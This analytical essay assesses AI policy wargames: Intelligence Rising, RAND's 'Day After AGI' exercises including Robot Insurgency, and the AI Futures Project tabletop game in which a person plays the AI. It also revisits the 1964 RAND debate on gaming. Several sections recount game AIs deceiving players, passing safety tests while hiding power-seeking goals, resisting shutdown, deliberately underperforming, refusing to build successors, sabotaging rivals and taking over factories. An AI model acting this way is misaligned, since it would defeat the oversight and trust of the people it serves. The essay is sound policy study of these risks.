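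Even when all parties kept a treaty and verified their safety work, the facilitators typically still rolled dice to decide how the game ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that we should all find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a roll of the dice. That is a reasonable opinion, but the games are not evidence for it. The designers put the dice there, so the rolls don't measure how dangerous transformative AI would be.

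### Who was playing

Most players were young, well educated, fairly affluent and from Europe or North America, and many already cared about the risks of AI. Their willingness to deploy is more surprising since one might expect such people to be unusually careful. But people who have read a lot about AI races may play out the race they expect.

At least 13 of the games were for university courses or student groups. Pauly found that Stanford students were much less cautious than officials in nuclear crisis games, so experienced officials might have played Intelligence Rising differently. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported that Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to officials in Washington.

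The players' backgrounds also make the findings about particular countries hard to trust. Teams playing China tended to prioritize safe AI, and unsafe systems often posed less risk in games that China won. But the players were mostly Westerners imagining how Chinese leaders would act, much as American officers had imagined Hanoi's leaders in the SIGMA games. The facilitators saw that players were more comfortable in Western roles, but doubted that they played those roles more accurately.

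Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This mattered because a dice roll decided an American election every two turns. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted international agreements and tended to end badly. How badly it ended depended on how players portrayed the new president, so the finding mainly reflects their views of Republicans.

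### The designers' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these problems. They write that the facilitators steered the stories, both deliberately and without meaning to, and that clients paid them for some of the games. They would like other teams to build their own games so that researchers can compare the results.

The facilitators still think their findings are useful, partly because they designed the game mainly to teach. A player who has watched an agreement collapse in the last ten minutes of a game may understand the difficulty of keeping one better than someone who has read about it. The facilitators also had the impression that players became more willing to take rapid change seriously.

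The technology tree also proved more accurate than its designers expected. They had made AI advance faster than their median forecasts, partly to show players that progress might be faster than they expected, and real AI then advanced at a similar pace. This is some evidence that the designers judged the technology well, but it doesn't show whether the players' decisions were realistic. The designers also gave the main roles to established firms, and so missed the importance of young companies such as OpenAI.

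Avin and colleagues cite experiments on forecasting decisions in real conflicts. People who were only asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position predicted its decisions poorly, while groups who acted out the conflict did much better. The experimenters could check these predictions against what the real parties had decided, but nobody can yet do that for the end of an AI race.

Running the game also changed the facilitators' views. They became more worried that an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western countries kept their independence. But the facilitators' beliefs had helped determine what happened in the games, so their change of mind is not independent support for either conclusion.

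CSER describes surveys of players before and after the game and promises publications based on them. The surveys could show whether the game changes players' beliefs, but not whether the new beliefs are correct.

The other source is a set of games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out of their study. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on newer research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. If government teams act earlier when they have this tree, their slowness in the older games was partly due to a shortage of ideas. If they don't, the limit of two actions a turn or the companies' built-in lead becomes a more likely explanation. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, also runs role-plays on other subjects. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes the charity's Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI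 in science, which the charity presented with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

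## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises with a simulated US cabinet

RAND ran its Cold War games some seventy years ago, and it now runs exercises in which a dozen or so people act as the American president's senior advisers during a crisis caused by AI. The exercises are one-sided because nobody plays China or an AI company, and the players respond instead to events that RAND's staff wrote in advance. The Berlin games and Intelligence Rising were interactive, with people on each side reacting to the other's moves.

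The exercises are part of an initiative that RAND launched in December 2023. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative's guiding question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. RAND uses the name Infinite Potential for both the game platform and its reports on the games.

### A two-hour meeting

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and other agencies meet to advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. The players speak for their departments' interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the job. They need no preparation, and the exercise takes two hours.

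The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, within the range Jones recommended. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news. They question the expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the President. In the second turn, the expert briefs them on a new, usually bad, development, and they make another recommendation. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first recommendation. In some runs the players also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done earlier.

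RAND researchers developed this format in the 1990s for their "The Day After" exercises about nuclear crises. Officials in those exercises also faced a future crisis, then returned to the present to discuss how to prepare for it.

Smith and colleagues think AGI is too uncertain for the government to rely mainly on policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through a series of crises, so they use the exercises to learn what information players seek and what capabilities and ready-made plans players wish they had. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

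In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. RAND's reports on five of the scenarios cover 46 runs.

Much of the series is about dangers other than a race. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten games with 119 participants, in which an accidentally released virus designed with AI causes a pandemic and several states and groups race to get similar weapons. Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to what the formal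 models study.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of this scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

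The players disagreed about what to recommend. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow, and were more willing to consider measures that might make a crisis between the two countries more dangerous.

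The players also discussed what was slowing American companies down. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Most of these arguments concern quantities that also appear in RAND's formal model of the race, the prisoner's dilemma by Abraham and colleagues.

| What the players argued about | The matching quantity in the formal model |
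|---|---|
| Whether the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage | A − B, the first-mover advantage |
| How dangerous a race is to humanity | c, the cost both countries bear |
| How much time is left | p, the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round |
| What is holding the companies back | 0.5 − x, how much accelerating improves a country's chance of being first |

This agreement is some evidence that the formal model includes the right factors. But the countries in the model know these values and agree about them, whereas a dozen advisers to the same government did not. A real government's estimate of c would depend on which advisers took part in the discussion and whose argument prevailed.

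Some players also reasoned in a way that the simplest version of the formal model leaves out. China is already accelerating in the script. In the Abraham game, danger does not deter a country whose rival is accelerating, so an adviser who reasoned the same way would recommend acceleration however dangerous AGI seemed. Yet the players who worried most about safety favoured an understanding with China. They may have thought that talks could still change Beijing's mind, or that a second country in the race would make the danger worse. Both ideas are reasonable, and an analyst could add either to the model.

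It is less clear that the players' beliefs caused their recommendations. Someone who arrives wanting to beat China has a reason to argue that the danger is small and the first-mover advantage large. Predd and colleagues could check this by telling some groups that the advantage would last and others that it would not. If both sets of groups made the same recommendations, the players were probably using their stated beliefs to justify what they already wanted to do.

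### Checking a claim to have AGI

Before they could settle any of this, the players had to decide whether to believe that China could plausibly reach AGI in a year and that the American company had already done so. The company was asking for help, so it had a reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims quickly and for itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a check could matter. Suppose the advisers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the company has AGI. The company would certainly announce AGI if it had it, and there is a 30% chance that it would announce it even if it didn't, by mistake or to get support. The announcement should then raise the advisers' estimate only to 45%. If the government also has a test that is right nine times out of ten, a positive result raises the estimate to 88% and a negative one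 lowers it to 8%.

The test works only if everyone agrees on what it should measure, and the players disagreed. Predd and colleagues found that how much time players thought the government had to act depended on how they defined AGI. Real governments have the same difficulty with claims such as Greg Brockman's about GPT-6 Astra.

European officials ran into a similar problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports exercises that used the Day After method with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 of them played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.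 The players also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves and had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them.

In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download and run for free. The government lost what influence it had, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the criminals.

Officials in four countries, facing different crises, asked for the same thing, but the scenarios encouraged them to. Shamir and colleagues gave the developer a reason to play down the risks, and Predd and colleagues gave the American company a reason to overstate its success. The games are better evidence that officials notice this problem than that it would determine the outcome of a real crisis.

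### Robot Insurgency

In Robot Insurgency, the players don't know at first who their opponent is. The first turn begins after 26 people in Los Angeles have died in a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Similar attacks are happening around the world. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

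RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues list the players in each run.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

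Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. Most players in the third run were junior analysts. This mix matters if analysts differ from officials as much as the students in Pauly's comparison did. Smith and colleagues don't compare the groups' recommendations in this way, or count how many players supported each one. They report that all four groups argued about who was responsible, so that argument was not limited to people who study AI professionally.

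The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. These responses are hard to combine, because a government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking it for close cooperation.

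The players therefore looked for measures that would be useful whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The next table uses invented scores out of 10 to show why such measures are attractive. It leaves out terrorists for simplicity.

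| Response | China is responsible | A rogue AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 8 | 0 |
| Cooperate with China | 0 | 8 |
| Strengthen defences only | 5 | 5 |

If both explanations are equally likely, mobilising and cooperating each score 4 on average, and strengthening defences scores 5. A player should choose mobilising or cooperating only when more than 62.5% sure who is responsible. A government that knew for certain would always score 8, so in this example finding out is worth 3 points.

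Waiting for an answer is also risky. The players said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. They also worried that another country might take advantage of the confusion, and wanted ways to deter it. A team this worried could persuade itself to confront China over something China had not done, and would then learn of its mistake in the second turn.

Once the players knew they were facing a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to work with China and thought the two governments should set up a private channel in advance for such an emergency. All four also wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any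 of this.

In every run, some players also argued that the country would need its own AI to defend itself, and asked for plans to keep developing it during the attack. Even an obvious loss of control did not persuade everyone to stop. Most formal models treat a catastrophe as a reason not to race, but these players saw one as an additional reason to build better AI. Shared danger usually discourages racing in the models, but it could encourage racing in a model that included the players' view, because falling behind would become more harmful as the danger grew. If real advisers thought the same way, a pause after a serious accident would be harder to agree on than the formal models suggest.

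### When the opponent is a script

Everyone who plays Two Moonshots hears about the American company's claim in the second turn, whatever they recommended in the first. Players who proposed talks don't find out whether Beijing would accept or cheat, and those who proposed slowing China down don't face retaliation.

Suppose a group recommends looser energy rules and government data for American laboratories, as a precaution against the Chinese programme. Chinese leaders might take this as proof that the United States meant to get AGI first, and double their spending. Washington could then take the larger budget as proof that its precaution had been necessary. In an interactive game, a team playing China could decide to double spending, and the Americans would have to respond. In Two Moonshots, the $200 billion programme appears in an intelligence report, and the players cannot find out whether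 an earlier American decision provoked it.

In game theory, a best response is the choice that does best against a particular choice by a rival. A one-sided exercise can show what American advisers consider their best response to a Chinese programme. It does not show whether China would keep its programme after seeing the American reaction, which an analyst would also need to know to find an equilibrium.

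The one-sided format is especially limiting for questions about sabotage. Another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, concerns acquiring or disrupting a rival's AI system. In Root's formal model, whether sabotage benefits the saboteur depends largely on what the victim does next. Advisers in a one-sided exercise can say whether they would approve an operation, what they would want to know about the target, and how much retaliation they expect, but their expectations could be badly wrong, as Rostow's were about Hanoi. The officials who played through his idea in SIGMA I-64 at least faced a North Vietnamese team, although Americans played it.

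A script has some advantages. Every group receives nearly the same information and no umpire decides the results of its moves, so when two groups disagree, the difference probably comes from the players. RAND did make small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes comparisons between those runs a little less exact. An exercise without opposing teams or elaborate adjudication is also short enough for busy officials, and RAND can repeat it many times.

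A real Principals Committee is one-sided too. Its members read reports about China and argue with their own colleagues about what the reports mean. The format is therefore fairly realistic for a single meeting, but less so for a crisis lasting weeks or months, when China's replies would reach the committee and change the argument.

The players also only advise an absent President, and only for two hours. They therefore have less reason to feel the responsibility that Davison saw in RAND's Cold War players, and may recommend a risky action more readily than someone who would have to order it.

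A computer can play the opponent instead. *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held with members of two US House committees. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can respond to moves that no scriptwriter expected. But its training covers how China has behaved so far, and no Chinese government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI.

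### Preparedness and prediction

Girven writes that the aim of the series is "not prediction but preparedness". This is a sensible aim for a one-sided exercise, because players don't need to know how China would behave to notice that the government lacks a private channel to Beijing or a backup for the power grid. Either could be useful in many emergencies, even if the crisis in the script never happens.

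Preparation costs money, however, and a government has to choose which preparations to fund. The players in Robot Insurgency asked for faster analysis of AI systems, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and shutdown switches in robots, among other things. A long list was to be expected, because Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what capabilities and plans players wanted, and set no budget. To decide whether shutdown switches are worth more than, say, a larger stock of vaccines, someone has to estimate how likely each emergency is, which requires some kind of prediction.

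The scenarios can also mislead readers about what is likely. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes AI companies that rehearse for the aftermath of a disaster, arguing that the news media treat the scenario as evidence of a threat and serious people's worry as a reason to worry. He also thinks such scripts assume that the public will panic. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups feared public panic too. Lawson is writing about companies rather than RAND, but his warning applies to anyone who cites Robot Insurgency as evidence that AI agents could seize factories. Smith and colleagues wrote the agents into the scenario because a loss of control could do enormous harm, while acknowledging that nobody knows what form it would take.

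Girven also describes the runs as a growing body of evidence about how people reason about AGI. Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs will allow them to judge which policies are best. Both aims depend on the players reasoning roughly as a real cabinet would, but two-thirds of the players in Robot Insurgency were analysts. A policy that the players prefer could also fail once an opponent responded to it.

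As a more modest next step, Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency and giving the players some of what they asked for, such as a quick and reliable way to identify the attacker. If the new groups still argued over whether to confront China or cooperate with it, better attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

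## The AI Futures Project's exercises, in which someone plays the AI

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the rogue AI agents follow a script. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit of AI forecasters, runs a tabletop exercise in which a person plays the AI, while others play the American president, the Chinese leadership and the head of a leading AI company. The AI can lie to the other players, bargain with them or exploit their quarrels. According to the group's *About Us*, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, then left and called for more openness from the top AI companies. He and his colleagues are best known for *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans by the end of 2027.

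### How the exercise works

The exercise takes about four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The original version starts at April 2027 in the written scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this date because they thought it was the last point they could forecast with much confidence. They expected that governments would not intervene in a major way before AI could do the work of a research engineer, and that no company would have security good enough to stop Chinese spies. After that point, they thought, governments would consider extreme moves.

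A newer version starts in January 2028, with an AI that matches the company's best engineers at coding. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a session in Montreal, lists the roles as the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Players do what they think the real person or group would do with the same knowledge and incentives. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain. A turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a four-hour session has room for at most eight turns.

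The players do not set the pace of AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler (2025) describes a session in which the AI's abilities grew as fast as *AI 2027* had forecast. Superintelligence arrives on schedule unless the players do something drastic to prevent it, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising had to roll dice for each discovery and could fail. Most of the project's sessions end with superintelligence, which suggests that players seldom manage to stop its development but is weak evidence of how hard it is to build.

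Other groups have changed the design. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, an event run in Europe by a group called Parzival's, gave players ten minutes for each month of a scenario starting in May 2027. They could respond to events more often than players with three-month turns, but had less time to negotiate in each turn.

### About 35 games and few published results

In a funding appeal, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported about 35 exercises. Players had included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers were planning several sessions in Washington for senior officials.

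In the organisers' brief account of how these games ended, the governments sometimes fail to act and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI sometimes does what people intended and sometimes doesn't. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have reached a third world war. According to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, many games end with one person taking over the world. The cyberattacks are unsurprising because the game opens just after a successful one. The takeovers are more interesting because most formal models of the race treat a company or a country as a single player, so they cannot show one person seizing control of it.

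These descriptions contain no counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues at least explained how they collected their recollections of Intelligence Rising, and RAND published who played in each run of Robot Insurgency. The AI Futures Project has published much less about its own games, although in 2025 it listed exercise results among the subjects its blog would cover.

Most of the detail about these exercises comes from players who chose to write about a session. They are probably the people the game impressed most, and dramatic sessions make better stories. Some sessions are played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what happened but not reveal who was there, so a reader can't tell whether a reckless president was played by a senior official or a student.

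Who plays may affect how the game ends. *AI #92: Behind the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes two games at a conference. Mowshowitz had heard that the one session with players from something like a national security background turned out rather hopefully. This fits Pauly's comparison of officials with students, but it is a second-hand account of a single game.

### The games and the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. After finishing one in which the race continues and goes terribly for humanity, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

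This way of writing resembles a game in which the authors make everyone's moves. In the real games, they saw moves that other people had thought of, and the organisers say the exercises helped them think about how AGI might go. Later players, in turn, start from the scenario's world, with its stolen AI and its forecast of progress, and the organisers recommend it as background reading, so a session that unfolds much as *AI 2027* did is not independent support for the forecast.

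Exercises also informed the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which presents a policy called Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, open all AI research to inspection, and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* argues that most AI policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. A game can be a harsher test, because whoever wrote the plan cannot make the other players accept it.

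### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

In 2026 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, described two sessions he had played in. One resembled Plan A, and the humans won it easily. The American government in that session was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

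In the other session, China had those qualities and also had to regard American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The remaining human players acted as they expected the real actors would. China could not get a treaty, and the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the outcome to the two countries' very different alternatives to a deal. The United States had more computing power, so it could refuse and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of AI. China expected to lose and would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first, and that finishing first is worth 10, finishing second 2, and losing control 0. A pause with equal shares is worth 6 to each side.

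| A government's estimate of the chance that a race ends in loss of control | What racing is worth to the United States | What racing is worth to China | What the pause is worth to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6 |

China prefers the pause in both rows, so making its government more worried would not change the outcome. The United States prefers the pause only if it puts the danger above about 29%, so the American disposition decides whether there is a treaty. This result depends on the American lead. If each country had an even chance of finishing first, both would prefer the pause at any level of danger above zero.

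By the same numbers, a different offer might have worked. An American government that puts the danger at 10% would reject 6 but accept 8, and China would still do better with the remaining 4 than with the 3.2 it gets from racing. But China could hardly propose this when its instructions were to treat American dominance as unacceptable. Those instructions may have ruled out the best deal available, in which case the AIs won partly because of how China's role was written and partly because of the balance of power.

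Two games are too few to show that the change in disposition caused the change in outcome. Even if dispositions had no effect and the AIs won half of all games, two games would produce one human victory and one AI victory half the time. Two assignments also changed between the games, since Beijing became unusually cautious and Washington no longer was. A third game in which neither government was unusually cautious would help show whether Beijing's caution made a difference.

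Other things varied too. Kokotajlo, who also took part in the session with a cautious China, thought the Chinese side could have pushed harder for an early deal. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to recover from a slow start. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the remaining computing power. The player in charge of the AIs draws their goals at random from a range that includes good, bad and mixed ones, and this time drew an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. With a kinder AI, the same players might have reached a good outcome without any treaty.

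Something like that happened in Mowshowitz's game. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work. The humans did well anyway because the dice had given the AIs almost ideal values.

A written scenario allows more control over such differences. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the world of *AI 2027* and makes two main changes: the leading company has two rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. The timeline stays the same so that readers can see the effects of those changes. But the scenario also makes the American government somewhat more competent and treats this as a minor change, although American competence and caution may have decided the outcomes of Kwa's sessions.

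### What an AI player adds

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a dice roll at the start determines what the AI wants, and the AI's player then decides how to get it. Adler rolled an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. Armstrong and colleagues instead reduced the winning AI's behaviour to a probability of disaster, and Intelligence Rising settles that behaviour with a dice roll at the end.

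The other players do not know the result of the roll and have to judge the AI by its behaviour, which can be nearly useless as evidence. Suppose they initially think the AI has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. Suppose also that a trustworthy AI always passes its safety tests, and an untrustworthy one passes 95% of the time because it knows what the testers are looking for. A pass should then raise their confidence only to 51%. In Kwa's session with the cautious China, the American laboratories missed the AI's desire for power because they looked mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed.

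The humans may trust the AI even without good evidence. Mowshowitz, who played Sam Altman of OpenAI until he lost control in a dice roll and switched to playing Elon Musk, came away thinking that everyone would hand decisions to the AIs as long as they seemed helpful, and that anyone who refused would lose to someone who didn't. When his team took its worries about the AI to the player acting as president, that player was busy with geopolitics and never replied. The pressure to delegate is the familiar prisoner's dilemma, but it continues after the AI exists, when most formal models of the race have already ended.

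Kwa noticed another danger that a fixed probability leaves out. An AI that faithfully follows its developer's written rules may still be so persuasive that the people it advises rewrite the rules to suit its values, and a system that was safe when it was built becomes dangerous. The AIs in his games also exploited any conflict among the humans, so a race between countries increased the danger even if neither country had skimped on safety.

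Other players have recalled AIs that slowed the race. In one session, misaligned AIs refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI would not work on more capable systems until people it trusted were running the company, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. Another AI, which meant well, kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. Its Western allies were horrified and took it for an enemy, but the player explained afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition.

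Race models rarely allow for an AI that refuses to help build its successor. Even an AI that fears its successor might not refuse, because it might reason, as companies do, that a rival's AI would go ahead anyway. But more capable AIs might understand the danger better than people do and find it easier to coordinate. The games cannot settle whether a real AI would refuse, but they do show that the models assume the builders alone decide whether to build the next system, an assumption that somebody ought to defend.

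### A human guessing what an AI would do

Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would have been. This should make the AI side too weak, but the facilitator can compensate by ruling that the AI's schemes succeed, and may then make it too strong.

A human player cannot demonstrate superhuman persuasion at the table, so somebody has to declare that the president is convinced. Mowshowitz found that the course of a game depends heavily on when the AI gains this ability. He thinks the ability must be possible, because an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then read every signal and rehearse each conversation against simulated people. Others at the same conference thought the best humans were already near the limit. Kwa doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games. If the sceptics are right,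 some of the AIs' easiest victories depend on rulings that give them an ability real AIs may never have.

The player also has to guess the AI's motives, which is harder than guessing those of Moscow or Hanoi, because the Americans who played those roles were imagining other human beings. A person playing the AI may bring their own ambition, a liking for a good story, or a professional theory of how AI goes wrong. AI safety researchers are likely to bring such a theory.

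It is unclear how many people should play the AI. One reader of Kwa's account objected that real AIs take many of their goals from each user's instructions, so there would be thousands or millions of AIs with different aims. Kokotajlo replied that the game had allowed for this, but that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a handful of factions was a fair approximation. His answer depends on computing power staying that concentrated and on the copies inside one company continuing to pursue the same goal. In Kwa's session, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, and during a power struggle at an American laboratory it mattered a great deal who was physically at the computers, writing those instructions.

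Some designers have tried to give the AI side more brainpower. Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, announced a role-playing game in which the players jointly act as one misaligned AI and the game master runs the humans. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposed letting an online crowd play the AI, so that it could think through far more than any player at the table. In the same discussion, someone who had played in an AI Futures game complained that clever strategies depended on whatever the game master had time to decide on the spot. A crowd would make that problem worse by producing more plans for one facilitator to judge, and its members would still be guessing at the AI's goals. The AI Futures Project has also considered an online version that runs on language models, which would put an actual AI in the role, though not a superintelligent one.

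## Whether a game's result counts as evidence

Players often leave an AI exercise with new opinions, but people have long disputed whether players learn anything about the world outside the game. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about this in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine doubted that crisis games were a sound way to do research, and the other two defended them. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* because he felt the issues were still relevant.

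All three had first-hand experience of the method. Schelling had helped design the Berlin games. Jones was a leading figure in the crisis games that Averch and Lavin (1964) describe in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, and the acknowledgements of that RAND study list Levine among the participants.

### The exchange of 1964

Levine worried mainly that a game can make a plausible story seem probable. A crisis can develop in many ways, but the players live through only one of them. They remember who betrayed whom, while the others stay abstract. Yet the designer chose the scenario, so playing it adds no evidence that it will happen.

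That logic is sound, but it is less clear how often people make the mistake. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about an AI war after watching players attack each other under rules that rewarded attacks. But Curtis LeMay played in one of the Pentagon's Vietnam games and still dismissed the results. A vivid game may mostly persuade people who were already inclined to believe it.

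Levine also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". A scenario set in the future depends on events that never happened, and the players do not share the characteristics of the people they play. He thought these substitutes could bias a game so much that it would not even suggest good hypotheses. He also expected some readers to mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion about policy if a report worded it like one. Readers can easily make this mistake with a sentence such as "companies almost always race", because they remember it long after they have forgotten the victory conditions.

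Jones answered the point about history by writing that an organiser can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He thought Israel and its Arab neighbours, who had been quarrelling for years, would probably still be quarrelling in 1970, and he expected the Greek and Turkish dispute over Cyprus to last too. He was right about both. Israel fought its neighbours in 1967 and 1973, and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. Jones considered such games an imperfect way to choose weapons and forces, but he could think of worse ones, such as refighting the last war.

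His method works better for slow-moving disputes than for fast-changing technology. The designer of an AI game can take the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, or the status of Taiwan, from current events. But the designer can't simply add future technology, because what that technology will be is the main thing in dispute.

Schelling defended games on different grounds. He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision that cannot see each other's plans, hear each other's arguments or know everything the other has done. This separation produces threats, bargains and misunderstandings. An analyst working alone cannot produce a real misunderstanding, because they know what both sides meant. By this definition, RAND's Day After exercises are not games, because they have only one team.

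He compared the problem to a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the face cannot judge how hard it is to find and has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a planner who thinks a message is obviously friendly has to try it on someone who does not know what it is supposed to mean. The player whose well-meaning AI alarmed its allies in one of the AI Futures Project's sessions misjudged a message in this way.

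A game provides better evidence that a message would fail than that it would succeed. If Americans playing the Soviet Union misread an American signal, real Soviet officials would probably have misread it too, since they had less in common with the Americans who sent it. If the players understood the signal, that is little evidence that Soviet officials would have understood it.

Schelling also argued that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is true, but a second analyst can add possibilities the first one missed without any game, as the State Department's written study of bombing North Vietnam showed that same year. A game also cannot show which of its unexpected moves matter. Schelling's argument is strongest for questions about how one side will interpret the other's behaviour, where a second analyst who has been told the plan is no help. The argument does not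 depend on games showing how probable anything is, which is what Levine objected to.

### What different kinds of game can support

In 1971, Shubik and Brewer found free-form games unrepeatable and rigid-rule games too narrow. They also complained that free-form games give researchers no tangible results. Their remedy was a game with "quasi-rigid" rules for one person and a computer. It was cheap, and many people could play it from the same starting point. But the player had no human opponent, so the game lost the misunderstandings and bargaining that Schelling valued. RAND's two Cold War Games had presented the same choice between realism and replicability.

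Later designers looked for a middle way. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a game played by human teams. Their play was recorded for later analysis, and the organisers could change an important variable and run the game again.

A game can be useful even if it ends differently each time. If twenty groups play the same crisis and twelve end it with a strike, that proportion is a result, and other researchers can check it by running the game with twenty more groups. A single free-form game gives no such proportion, and neither do several games that start from different situations.

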